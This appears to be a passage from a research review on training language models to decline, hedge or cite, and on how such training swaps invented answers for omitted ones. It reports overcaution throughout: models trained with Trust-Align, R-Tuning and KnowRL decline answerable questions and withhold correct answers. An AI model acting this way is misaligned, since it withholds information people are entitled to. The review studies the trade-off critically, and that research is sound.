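Joren and colleagues also tried to train Mistral 7B to decline questions when the documents were insufficient. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 questions with documents, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 cases where these were insufficient. On Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the share of questions the model declined fell from 11.8% to 2.2% after training, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Training on the same questions without any "I don't know" answers cut refusals to zero, so the 400 examples had some effect, but much less than the 1,600 ordinary answers.

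It worked better to leave the model unchanged and add a small separate program that withheld answers based on both the model's confidence and the sufficiency label. This raised accuracy by 2% to 10% on the questions the system answered, and a developer could adjust how many it answered.

### Trust-Align: learning to cite and decline

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, got much larger changes with DPO. They built the preference pairs for their method, Trust-Align, as follows:

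1. They collected about 10,000 questions and retrieved documents for each.
2. They mixed relevant and irrelevant documents to make about 70,000 combinations, including some in which the documents looked relevant but lacked the answer.
3. GPT-4 combined the known correct facts and their citations into the preferred response. If the documents contained none of the facts, the preferred response was a refusal.
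4. A fine-tuned Llama-2 7B answered the same questions, and about 19,000 of its worst answers became the rejected responses.

The rejected answers included some that left out facts, refused needlessly, were unsupported, or had wrong or redundant citations. These pairs therefore penalise omission directly, unlike most of the preference data described earlier.

The table compares Llama-3 8B trained with Trust-Align to the same model trained with FRONT, an earlier method that trains models to cite but hardly ever to decline to answer. "Coverage" is the share of the needed facts in the documents that the model stated, averaged over answerable questions, which are those for which the documents supported at least one needed fact. A refusal counts as zero. Each cell gives FRONT's percentage, then Trust-Align's.

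| Test | Coverage | Answerable questions answered | Unanswerable questions declined | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) | 79.0 / 50.6 | 99.8 / 68.2 | 2.4 / 64.8 | 66.1 / 88.3 |
| QAMPARI (questions with lists as answers) | 29.7 / 31.1 | 100 / 49.8 | 0 / 89.1 | 20.4 / 58.8 |
| ELI5 (questions needing explanations) | 55.2 / 18.2 | 100 / 35.3 | 0.6 / 89.7 | 44.7 / 50.2 |

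Trust-Align improved citations on all three tests and made the model far better at recognising when the documents held no answer. But on ASQA and ELI5 the model also left out much more of what the documents did say. Most of the loss on ASQA came from over-refusal (declining questions it could have answered), because when it did answer an answerable question, its coverage was about 74%, not far below FRONT's 79%. It declined about 211 more unanswerable ASQA questions than FRONT did, but also about 193 more answerable ones.

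The headline scores do not show this drop in coverage. Song and colleagues average scores for answers, refusals and citations into one Trust-Score, which rose by 13 to 36 points on these tests. Even the answer score rose on ELI5, from 19.0 to 20.8, although coverage fell by two thirds. The answer score combines coverage with a second average over all the questions the model answered, and a model raises that second average by declining unanswerable questions.

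Some refusals that count as correct may also be omissions. ELI5's answer key has only three facts per question, so documents could contain a good explanation and still count as having no answer.

Learning to cite seems to have reduced coverage much less than learning to decline did. When Song and colleagues left out the unanswerable questions, Llama-3 8B answered every question on ASQA, with a citation score of 81.4 and coverage of about 72%, estimated from its published scores. Including those questions raised the citation score to 88.3 but cut coverage to 51%.

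### Reinforcement learning for the same goals

Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) used GRPO instead in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*. Their method, Ground-GRPO, trains the model first on 300 answerable questions and then on 3,000 questions, some of them unanswerable. A statement that contains a correct answer earns a reward of 0.5. It gains another 0.5 if its citation supports it and loses 0.5 if not. In the second stage, the model also earns 0.5 for attempting an answerable question and up to 1 for declining an unanswerable one.

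With these numbers, if a model would give one correct, properly cited answer to an answerable question, its reward for attempting that question is 1.5. Declining then has the higher expected reward only if the chance that the documents lack the answer is above 60%.

Sim and colleagues added this training to several models, including a Qwen3-8B already trained with SFT and DPO on Trust-Align's data. The table shows that model's scores before and after Ground-GRPO.

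| Test | Answers | Refusals | Citations | Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 63.2 → 47.6 | 64.9 → 63.0 | 77.0 → 94.9 | 68.4 → 68.5 |
| QAMPARI | 51.8 → 42.8 | 75.1 → 70.3 | 53.2 → 47.1 | 60.0 → 53.4 |
| ELI5 | 21.7 → 25.4 | 58.8 → 67.6 | 42.0 → 62.9 | 40.8 → 52.0 |

On ASQA, the overall score barely changed because the citation score rose 18 points while the answer score fell 16. Every measure improved on ELI5, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Sim and colleagues give two possible reasons for the worse answers on the other tests. The scoring is based on exact wording, so it may miss correct answers, and the strict reward may teach the model to give only one or two confident answers when the documents contain more.

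The formula doesn't obviously favour such short lists, since each additional correct, well-cited answer earns another point and wrong answers aren't penalised. But a correct answer with a bad citation earns zero in total, so a model gains nothing by including a correct answer if it can't identify the document that supports it.

*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for judging whether the retrieved passages contain enough evidence before rewarding its answer. Half of the training examples include the evidence, and the other half replace it with similar-looking passages. A response in the right format earns 0.5, plus another 1 if it also correctly judges whether the evidence is sufficient. Only then can it earn more, by quoting the right evidence and giving the right answer. When the evidence is missing, the model may still offer a tentative answer from memory with a warning,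 which gives the user more than a refusal alone would.

Zhao and colleagues also tested released versions of Trust-Align and of ARENA, a method whose reward does not account for missing evidence. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of answerable questions that a judge marked correct, and the second is the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model declined to answer or gave a warning.

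| Model | QASPER (questions about research papers) | HotpotQA (questions combining several facts) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompting only | 78.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 60.8 |
| Trust-Align 8B | 9.7 / 97.6 | 22.6 / 88.7 |
| ARENA 8B | 69.2 / 0.4 | 87.8 / 0.0 |
| GRACE on Qwen3-4B | 74.3 / 74.9 | 91.6 / 66.2 |

Trust-Align declined to answer these questions far too often, while ARENA almost never declined. GRACE avoided both extremes, though on QASPER it gave about 55 fewer correct answers and 82 more correct warnings than the untrained model. GRACE also had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on questions from the same two datasets. Most of the answers are short, so these tests measure whether a model withheld a whole answer but not whether it left out part of a long one.

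### Preferring the documents to memory

A model can have the right passage in its prompt and still answer from memory. To discourage this, Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, reward responses that would be much less likely without the documents:

Reward = (log-probability with all documents − log-probability without the most important one) / √length

The most important document is the one whose removal lowers the response's probability the most. If removing it lowers the log-probability of a 100-token response by 20, the reward is 20/10 = 2. If the model would have written the same response from memory, removing the document barely changes the log-probability, so the reward is close to zero even if the answer is correct.

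A response can also earn this reward by copying a mistake from a document. Tan and colleagues therefore set the rescaled reward to 0 if the answer is wrong.

On a test designed so that memorized knowledge would not help, Tan and colleagues found that models trained with the new reward were over 3 points more accurate than comparable models trained without it. They did not measure coverage. Their formula uses only the most important document, so a long answer could score well by relying on that document alone. An older reward that they used for comparison, the share of supporting documents that the answer cites, is closer to a measure of coverage, but it depends only on whether the citation markers are present.

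### Adding a checklist to the reward

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether rewarding support alone causes omission. They trained two models with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, half of which came with documents. For each prompt, two language models listed the points a good answer should cover, and a third merged the lists. The coverage score runs from 0 to 1. The required points are worth 0.8, and optional points count only once the answer includes all the required ones.

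"Supported" below is the percentage of answers in which every sentence was supported by the documents, or by general knowledge if there were no documents. "Preference" is a small bonus for answers that a judge prefers to the original model's.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: supported | Qwen3-4B: coverage | Llama 8B: supported | Llama 8B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4 | 0.459 | 20.6 | 0.364 |
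| Support only | 41.2 | 0.334 | 51.2 | 0.163 |
| Support, number of supported sentences, preference | 30.8 | 0.418 | 49.6 | 0.223 |
| Support and checklist | 25.8 | 0.480 | 49.9 | 0.457 |
| Support, checklist and preference | 27.3 | 0.499 | 38.2 | 0.461 |
| Checklist only | 9.7 | 0.546 | 14.9 | 0.528 |

Rewarding support alone roughly doubled the share of fully supported answers but made both models leave out more. With the checklist added, both models beat the originals on both support and coverage. For Llama, a version that DeepSeek trained to reason, the checklist nearly tripled coverage compared with the support-only reward and barely reduced support. Qwen's gain in support was much smaller.

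The third row is also the best direct evidence against measuring completeness by counting claims. After training with that reward, Qwen's answers contained more factual statements than before (19.9, up from 16.0) but covered less of the checklist.

These are averages over four tests, only two of which supply documents, so they don't isolate the effect of grounding. Long answers are more likely to fail the support measure, since one unsupported sentence fails the whole response. When a prompt came with documents, the models that wrote the checklist had the same documents, so the checklist can show which information from those documents an answer left out, but probably not what a search failed to find.

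### Can links to sources reveal an omission?

Roberts and colleagues argue that this last kind of omission will become the main problem for clinical tools. A patient's record may be too long to fit in a prompt, so these tools often search it and pass a few extracts to the model. If the summary invents a diagnosis, the doctor can follow its link to the source and see that the diagnosis isn't there. An omitted diagnosis has no link to follow. The only complete check, they write, is to read the whole record, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary.

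They also expect the problem to become relatively more important, because language models have improved much faster than the core methods of search. As an example, they cite the first round of a 2020 contest to search research on COVID-19, which a basic system from the 1960s won. (By the third round, when developers had data for tuning their systems, modern methods were clearly better.)

Roberts and colleagues have little direct evidence about clinical tools, and they know of no large study of the harm caused by these tools' omissions. In an ongoing interview study by the lead author, all 8 clinicians raised hallucinations as a concern, but none had seriously considered omissions until asked.

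Results from other fields support part of the argument. On ASQA, FRONT's answers contained 79% of the needed facts that were in the documents, but only about 42% of all the needed facts. If the model took little from memory, the documents held roughly half of the needed facts, and the search caused far more of the omissions than the model did. Trust-Align lowered the two figures to 51% and 24%, so training can make the model's share of the omissions much larger. The documents also mattered in Joren and colleagues' results on Musique, where Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 83% of questions correctly with sufficient documents and 50% with insufficient ones, though the questions in the second group may also have been harder.

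The ASQA figures also show that omissions can be measured, given a list of what an answer should contain. In the usual method, as Roberts and colleagues describe it, a person lists the "nuggets", small pieces of information that a perfect answer would include, and an assessor marks which ones appear. Checking the retrieved passages for the same nuggets would distinguish those the search failed to find from those the model left out even though they were in the passages.

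It is hard to know whether the list is complete. In TREC, a series of search evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST, people can't read every document for every query, so they judge only the top results from a varied group of search systems. They miss any relevant document that none of those systems ranked highly, so a measured recall of 90% is better understood as an upper limit. Language models can reduce the work, but Roberts and colleagues warn that a model able to grade the results reliably could have done the search itself.

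Their claim is therefore right about links, but too pessimistic if it means that only a doctor reading the record can help. A program could go through the whole record in sections and list critical facts to check each summary against, much as Fox and colleagues did with consultation transcripts. This would be slow and miss some facts, but it would not take up the doctor's time. Roberts and colleagues themselves recommend combining human and automatic assessment when a hospital introduces such a tool, and expect models that can read longer prompts to omit less.

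Developers can also train a model to search more thoroughly. In *PROGRESS* (2026), a teacher model writes the searches that a question requires, and an agent learning to search earns rewards for matching them and for its final answer. The matching reward is an F1 score, so it falls when the agent skips one of the teacher's searches, but also when the agent adds a useful search that the teacher didn't include.

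## When does teaching a model to decline replace invention with omission?

Many questions come without documents, so the model can draw only on its memory. Declining prevents an invention when the model doesn't know the answer, but is an omission when it does. A higher refusal rate can reflect either, so it helps to look together at the shares of questions a model answers correctly, answers wrongly and declines.

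### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that such guesses survive training because developers tune models to do well on tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, a guess can raise the score but never lower it, so declining is never the best response, however unsure the model is.

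Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine used this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains some invention. They conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't help much, because on nearly all the tests developers care about, a model that admits uncertainty would still score lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses.

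The argument explains why a model guesses when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues have a separate result on why it lacks the fact, which covers information with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pre-trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers did not train a model to test whether different grading would stop the guessing, but others have since done so.

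### How sure should a model be before it answers?

Suppose a correct answer earns +1, a wrong answer earns −1 and declining earns *r*. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being correct, then on average

Reward for answering = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

Answering pays only when 2*p* − 1 is greater than *r*, which means

*p* > (1 + *r*)/2

When *r*, the reward for declining, is 0, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. At 40%, answering would earn −0.2 on average and declining would earn 0. When *r* is +1, the threshold is 100%, so a model could get the highest possible reward by declining every question. When *r* is −1, the threshold is 0%, so the model should always guess.

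Changing the penalty for a wrong answer also moves the confidence threshold above which answering scores better than declining. Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state a confidence target *t* in its instructions, give nothing for declining and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. For a target of 75% the deduction is 3 points. (They print 2, which would set the threshold at 67%.) Stating the target lets a model adjust to it. If the penalty is hidden, a model that declines often will do better on some tests and worse on others than a model that rarely declines.

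The formula assumes that the model can act on *p*. In GRPO, it can learn to do so from its own samples. Suppose it writes eight responses to a question, of which two are correct, four are wrong and two say "I don't know". With *r* = 0, the average reward is −0.25, so declining earns more than the average and becomes more likely. If four were correct and two wrong, the average would be +0.25 and declining would become less likely. The correct answers become more likely in both cases.

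### Labelling unknown questions in advance

Early methods such as R-Tuning (2024) taught refusal by imitation, fine-tuning a model on examples that respond "I don't know" to questions whose answers it doesn't know. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a version of R-Tuning to compare with their own method. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was correct, replaced the answer in the training data with "I don't know".

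R-Tuning avoids training the model to state facts it never learned, a problem Gekhman and colleagues identified. But its labels describe the model before training, and the model may learn to decline better than it learns when to decline. In Wei and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model got 83.0% right. After R-Tuning on factual questions, it declined 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right. Its error rate fell from 16.3% to 6.4%, so measuring only errors would have shown an improvement.

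### TruthRL: three possible rewards

TruthRL uses GRPO with the rewards from the formula above: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues compared it with a two-valued version in which declining also earns −1. They trained on CRAG questions and tested on CRAG and three other question sets. The table shows averages for the models without retrieved documents.

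| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: correct / wrong / declined (%) | Qwen2.5 7B: correct / wrong / declined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8 / 75.2 / 0 | 21.3 / 78.7 / 0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 | 9.8 / 11.3 / 78.9 |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |

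The two-valued reward almost eliminated refusals, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument. It also produced the most correct answers, so some of the guesses it encouraged were right.

The Llama results show over-refusal clearly. R-Tuning and TruthRL declined nearly the same share of questions, but R-Tuning lost 12.2 points of correct answers and TruthRL lost 1.1. TruthRL was evidently much better at choosing which questions to decline. It did less well on Qwen, where it lost almost a fifth of the original model's correct answers, though R-Tuning lost more than half.

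TruthRL also rarely declined mathematics problems. On GSM8K, it answered 84.6% correctly and 12.7% incorrectly, and declined 2.7%. On CRAG questions of the form "Which is larger, A or B?", which encourage guessing, correct answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9% and wrong ones fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, so declining accounted for only part of the improvement.

Wei and colleagues varied the reward for declining as well, which gives a direct test of the threshold formula. These results are for Llama on CRAG, with retrieved documents:

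| Reward for declining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

A higher reward for refusing produced more refusals and fewer errors, as expected. Raising it from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by 1.1 points. Raising it from 0 to +0.5 reduced wrong answers by only 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1 points, so most of the extra refusals from the second increase replaced correct answers.

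Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for refusing gives the best balance, but their main score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, also counts a refusal as 0. If a refusal counted as half a correct answer, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

They also tried a reward of +1 for declining, but only on questions for which all 256 sampled answers had been wrong. With retrieved documents, this lowered the average share of correct answers from 44.4% to 42.1% and left errors almost unchanged. They attribute the failure to the fixed list of unknown questions, which isn't updated as the model learns during training.

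### KnowRL: a higher score without more correct answers

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for an explicit refusal and −1 for a mistake. If the model's chance of being correct is *p*, answering earns 3*p* − 1 on average and declining earns 1, so answering earns more only when *p* is above two thirds. The total reward also includes one point for the right format, plus the share of claims in the model's reasoning that a knowledge base supports.

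The study trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models and tested them on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and 300 from a Chinese counterpart. Each table cell gives the percentages before and after training.

| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, English | 1.7 → 1.7 | 78.0 → 57.7 | 20.3 → 40.7 | 2.1 → 2.8 |
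| Skywork, English | 2.3 → 2.0 | 76.3 → 60.3 | 21.3 → 37.7 | 3.0 → 3.2 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 6.0 → 6.7 | 68.3 → 58.3 | 25.7 → 35.0 | 8.1 → 10.3 |
| Skywork, Chinese | 9.0 → 7.3 | 67.0 → 52.3 | 24.0 → 40.3 | 11.8 → 12.3 |

On the English questions, the DeepSeek model got 5 out of 300 right before training and 5 afterwards. It attempted 178 questions instead of 239, so its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.1% to 2.8%. Skywork's accuracy on attempted questions rose too, although it got 6 right instead of 7. Even an F1 score that combines overall accuracy with accuracy on attempted questions rose for DeepSeek, from 1.86 to 2.09. (Amatya and colleagues found the same effect of excluding refusals when they tested the released model.)

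Replacing 61 wrong answers with refusals without losing any correct ones is an improvement, but it doesn't increase the number of questions the model can answer correctly. SFT on the same task had the opposite effect. The DeepSeek model answered 23 of the English questions correctly, but its error rate rose to 83.3%.

Accuracy on attempted questions is still useful for checking whether a model chose its refusals well, because declining at random would leave it about the same. Ren and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they let the models answer with some randomness and averaged five runs. On the Chinese questions, Skywork's refusals rose from 35.0% to 68.3%, its correct answers fell from 7.1% to 3.3%, and its accuracy on attempted questions fell only from 11.0% to 10.3%. The extra refusals seem to have been no better targeted than random ones, so the model withheld more than half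 of the correct answers it would otherwise have given.

That loss was worthwhile under KnowRL's reward, because a model that is right about a tenth of the time is far below the two-thirds threshold and should decline almost everything. But a user who could easily check doubtful answers might prefer to have them.

The reward for declining seems to have caused most of the change in DeepSeek's behavior. Without the check on its reasoning, the model still declined 37.3% of the English questions and got 60.7% wrong. When a refusal earned −1 instead of +1, refusals rose at first, then fell as the model learned to guess. It ended up getting 78.7% wrong and declining 20.3%, close to where it had started.

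### FAITH: telling the model what it knows

In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) add an estimate of the model's knowledge to the prompt. They sample six answers to each training question. If at least one is correct, they class the model as having the knowledge, and if all six mean the same thing, they class it as "honest". The two classifications give four states, which the prompt describes in words. For new questions, another model predicts the state without the six samples.

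The reward is 1 for a correct answer plus a term for the state, which can be +2, +1, −1 or −2. In the published formula, this term depends on the question and not on the response, so it adds the same amount to every response to a question, and declining can't score higher than a wrong guess. The earlier SFT stage also discourages refusals, because its target is always the correct answer, even when the prompt describes the model as not knowing it. This may be why the model never declined in Amatya and colleagues' reproduction.

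FAITH may do more to help models state what they already know. Dong and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B trained with FAITH correctly answered 73.8% of the questions classed as known, against 61.5% with ordinary SFT. These figures are averages over three sets of questions, taken before a final retrieval step. Replacing a wrong answer with a correct one reduces both invention and omission, without any need to decline. Truthfulness, their other measure, rose from 38.2% to 45.7%, but it combines correct answers to known questions with refusals of unknown ones, so we can't tell from it how the remaining questions divided between wrong answers and unnecessary refusals.

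### Why fewer errors usually cost correct answers

An ideal model would decline exactly the questions it would otherwise get wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, suspect that this is impossible, at least for models answering factual questions from memory. A model can be well *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help it choose which questions to decline.

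The relevant measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Yona and colleagues report that published values for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

In a simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 got 25% of its answers wrong. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of its correct answers, or 39 of the 75 it would have got right in every 100 questions. At an AUROC of 0.85, the model still lost about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

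TruthRL cut Llama's errors from 53.1% to 20.5% and lost few correct answers because the original model was wrong more often than right, which left many hopeless guesses to remove. Even after training, 40% of the answers the model attempted without documents were wrong. Reducing that to 5% would probably have meant losing many more correct answers.

Yona and colleagues recommend that researchers plot how many correct answers a model still gives at each error rate. A method that only makes the model more cautious moves it along the same curve, while a better method yields more correct answers at the same error rate. A single before-and-after comparison often can't show which of these happened.

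### Saying how sure the model is

Yona and colleagues want models to give doubtful answers with a warning instead of withholding them. Suppose a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers. Declining to give any of them would avoid about 40 errors but lose about 60 correct answers. Hedging would keep all 100 and mark them as uncertain.

Yona and colleagues call the aim *faithful uncertainty*. The confidence a model expresses should match its actual confidence, measured by how likely it would be to give a conflicting answer if asked again. Hedging every answer would not qualify, because the hedges would then carry no information. The aim concerns only the model's own behaviour, so in principle a model can achieve it without being able to identify which of its answers are true. However, a model that makes the same mistake every time will state it confidently. They accept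 this and say that only more knowledge can fix such errors.

They also redefine a hallucination as a *confident* error. Part of the improvement therefore comes from no longer counting hedged false statements as hallucinations. Whether a hedged false statement does less harm depends on how it is used. A doctor who reads that a dose is "probably 5 mg, but check" can look it up, while a program that extracts only the number will use it without the warning.

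There is some evidence that models can learn to do this. Yona and colleagues cite promising early results from prompting, fine-tuning and adjusting a model's internal representations. They also cite findings that reasoning models express their confidence better than other models, even though longer reasoning often increases invention.

Training a model to hedge accurately is difficult, though. Current models usually sound sure even when they would give conflicting answers if asked again, and preference tuning tends to make them more overconfident. Fine-tuning on examples of hedging has the same problem as R-Tuning, since the right amount of doubt changes as the model learns. A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a name is rare, instead of drawing on its own uncertainty. Users may prefer confident answers. Yona and colleagues make their case by argument and simulation,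 so it remains to be shown that people make better decisions with hedged answers than with refusals.

Hedging stops being useful at very low confidence. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that is "1/365 certain" of a birthday, which is no better than picking a date at random. For most purposes, it seems best to hedge when an answer is doubtful but still informative, and to decline when it is little more than a guess.

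### When only part of a long answer is uncertain

Suppose a user asks for a biography, and the model could include ten facts. It gives eight of them a 95% chance each of being correct and the other two, which are dates, a 30% chance each. The table shows how many correct and wrong facts the user could expect.

| Response | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|
| States all ten | 8.2 | 1.8 |
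| States eight, hedges the dates | 8.2 (0.6 hedged) | 1.8 (1.4 hedged) |
| States eight, leaves out the dates | 7.6 | 0.4 |
| Declines to answer | 0 | 0 |

Declining the whole request because two facts are doubtful would lose more than seven correct ones. A crude reward can still encourage this. Suppose an error-free response scores +1, a response with any error scores −1 and declining scores 0. If the facts are independent, all ten have only a 6% chance of being right, so declining would score higher on average than the full biography. The eight surer facts have a 66% chance of all being right, so leaving out only the two doubtful dates would score higher than either. The model has to learn to apply the threshold to each fact instead of the whole response.

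*Only Say What You Know* describes a method for this called calibration-aware generation. The model first reasons about the question at length and marks each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable. It then writes an answer based on the reliable steps. The researchers create the training data as follows:

1. The original model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. A checker splits each reasoning step into claims and searches for evidence. The step's score is the share of its claims that the evidence supports.
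3. Steps that score above a threshold become "reliable" and the others "unreliable". (Steps with nothing to check have a label of their own.)
4. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, keeping what the reliable steps support and softening or removing what depends on unreliable ones. Its instructions forbid new information.
5. SFT trains the model to produce the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer.

Smaller models then get a second stage, in which they write their own responses and a larger trained model guides them piece by piece.

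The model should include a step when its chance of being true is at least *u*₂/(*u*₁ + *u*₂), where *u*₁ is the benefit of including a true step and *u*₂ is the harm of including a false one. If the benefit and harm are equal, this threshold is 50%. In tests, thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 gave the best F1 scores. Lower thresholds let through more errors, and higher ones discarded too much useful content.

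Each cell in the next table shows precision, then claim-count recall, averaged over five tests of long answers. "Refusal training" teaches the model to decline whole requests.

| Model | Original | Refusal training | Labelled reasoning | With second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 / 75.0 | 40.4 / 41.2 | 64.1 / 68.7 | 65.0 / 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 / 79.4 | 32.5 / 32.1 | 70.8 / 73.1 | 69.7 / 76.8 |
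| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 / 79.9 | 47.3 / 47.3 | 72.5 / 78.8 | – |

Refusal training cut claim-count recall by about 40% to 60%. Precision also fell, probably because refusals contain no claims and seem to count as zero, rather than because the remaining answers became less accurate. Labelling the reasoning raised precision by 9 to 11 points and lowered claim-count recall by 1 to 6 points. The second stage recovered about two thirds of the lost recall for the 4B model and more than half for the 8B model.

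Both parts of the method mattered. For Qwen3-14B, the full method raised the average F1 score from 67.5 to 73.1. The score reached only 69.7 without the labels and 68.0 when training kept the original answers. Switching some labels from "unreliable" to "reliable" made the model's answers longer, and the opposite switch made them shorter.

Each label covers a whole reasoning step, which is still coarser than a single fact. With a threshold of 0.4, a step with two supported claims and three unsupported ones counts as reliable. A step may also be marked unreliable only because the search found no evidence for a true but obscure fact, and the model then learns to withhold that fact.

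The method probably causes more omission than the recall figures suggest. Answers became 56% to 63% shorter, depending on the model, yet claim-count recall hardly changed. Some of the missing text was presumably repetition or error, but a long answer can also lose many true facts beyond the first K without scoring lower. The scores also don't distinguish facts the model hedged from facts it left out, although a hedged fact still gives the reader something to check.

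## Can training stop a model from inventing a missing input?

Some requests can't be carried out as written, however much the model knows. A user may forget to attach an article, ask for live data the model has no tool to fetch, leave a quantity out of a problem, ask a question with a false premise, or set two contradictory rules. GPT-4o usually failed Hao and colleagues' tests of such requests.

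*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the user left out. A good reply points this out and asks for the weight. It can also explain that the dose is 5 mg for every kilogram, so a 10 kg dog would need 50 mg. A reply that assumes a weight without saying so invents an input, and a bare "I can't answer that" omits useful information that doesn't depend on the weight.

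Missing inputs should be easier to handle than unknown facts. A model often can't identify which of its memories are wrong, but it can detect a missing input by reading the prompt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognise unsolvable problems but fail to flag them. If that is right, training mostly has to change how the model responds once it detects that an input is missing.

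### Why rewards for finishing a task encourage invention

Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards only correct answers, so it discourages "I don't know" just as Wei and colleagues' two-valued reward did. Every training problem also has an answer, so the model never trains on one where it should stop instead of answering.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested four small models on unanswerable word problems before and after reinforcement finetuning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of one set of problems before the training and 8% after it. The other three models also declined fewer after training, although none had declined many before.

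As a remedy, researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems so that they could no longer be solved, usually by deleting a condition or making it vague. In one original problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The erased number must be 7. The rewritten version doesn't say that the list starts at 1, so many answers are possible. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, while a model trained on rewritten problems worked out that it couldn't determine the answer.

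Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with problems rewritten to be unsolvable. The model still earned 1 for correctly solving a solvable problem. It also earned 1 for answering "I don't know" to an unsolvable one, and 0 for anything else. Each cell gives the percentage after ordinary training, then the percentage after training that included the unsolvable problems.

| Model | Unsolvable mathematics declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | School problems solved (GSM8K) | Competition problems solved (AMC 2023) |
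|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 75 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 1 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

The three larger models learned to decline with a modest drop in solved problems. The losses look larger in the competition column, but that test has only 40 problems, and the smallest model lost 10 points on it while barely learning to decline unsolvable math problems. Some of those losses are probably noise.

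The results on factual questions are weak evidence for Shi and colleagues' view that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. They tested no *answerable* factual questions, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. The models may have learned to do this, since R-Tuning's refusals spread in the opposite direction, from factual questions to school mathematics.

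The reward also encourages some over-refusal. Suppose the model thinks a problem has a probability *q* of being unsolvable, and would solve it with probability *p* if it were solvable. Answering earns (1 − *q*) × *p* on average and declining earns *q*, so declining pays when

*q* > *p*/(1 + *p*)

For an easy problem with *p* = 0.9, the model should decline if its estimated probability that something is missing is above 47%. For a hard problem with *p* = 0.25, the threshold is 20%.

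The share of unsolvable problems in the training data also matters. If half the problems were unsolvable and the model couldn't tell which, it would do best to decline every problem. When Shi and colleagues raised the share to 50%, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. A share of 1% was too small to teach the models much. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the problems o3-mini had rewritten and accepted 87%, so the training may sometimes have rewarded the model for declining a problem that still had a solution.

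### Reinforcement learning is not the only cause

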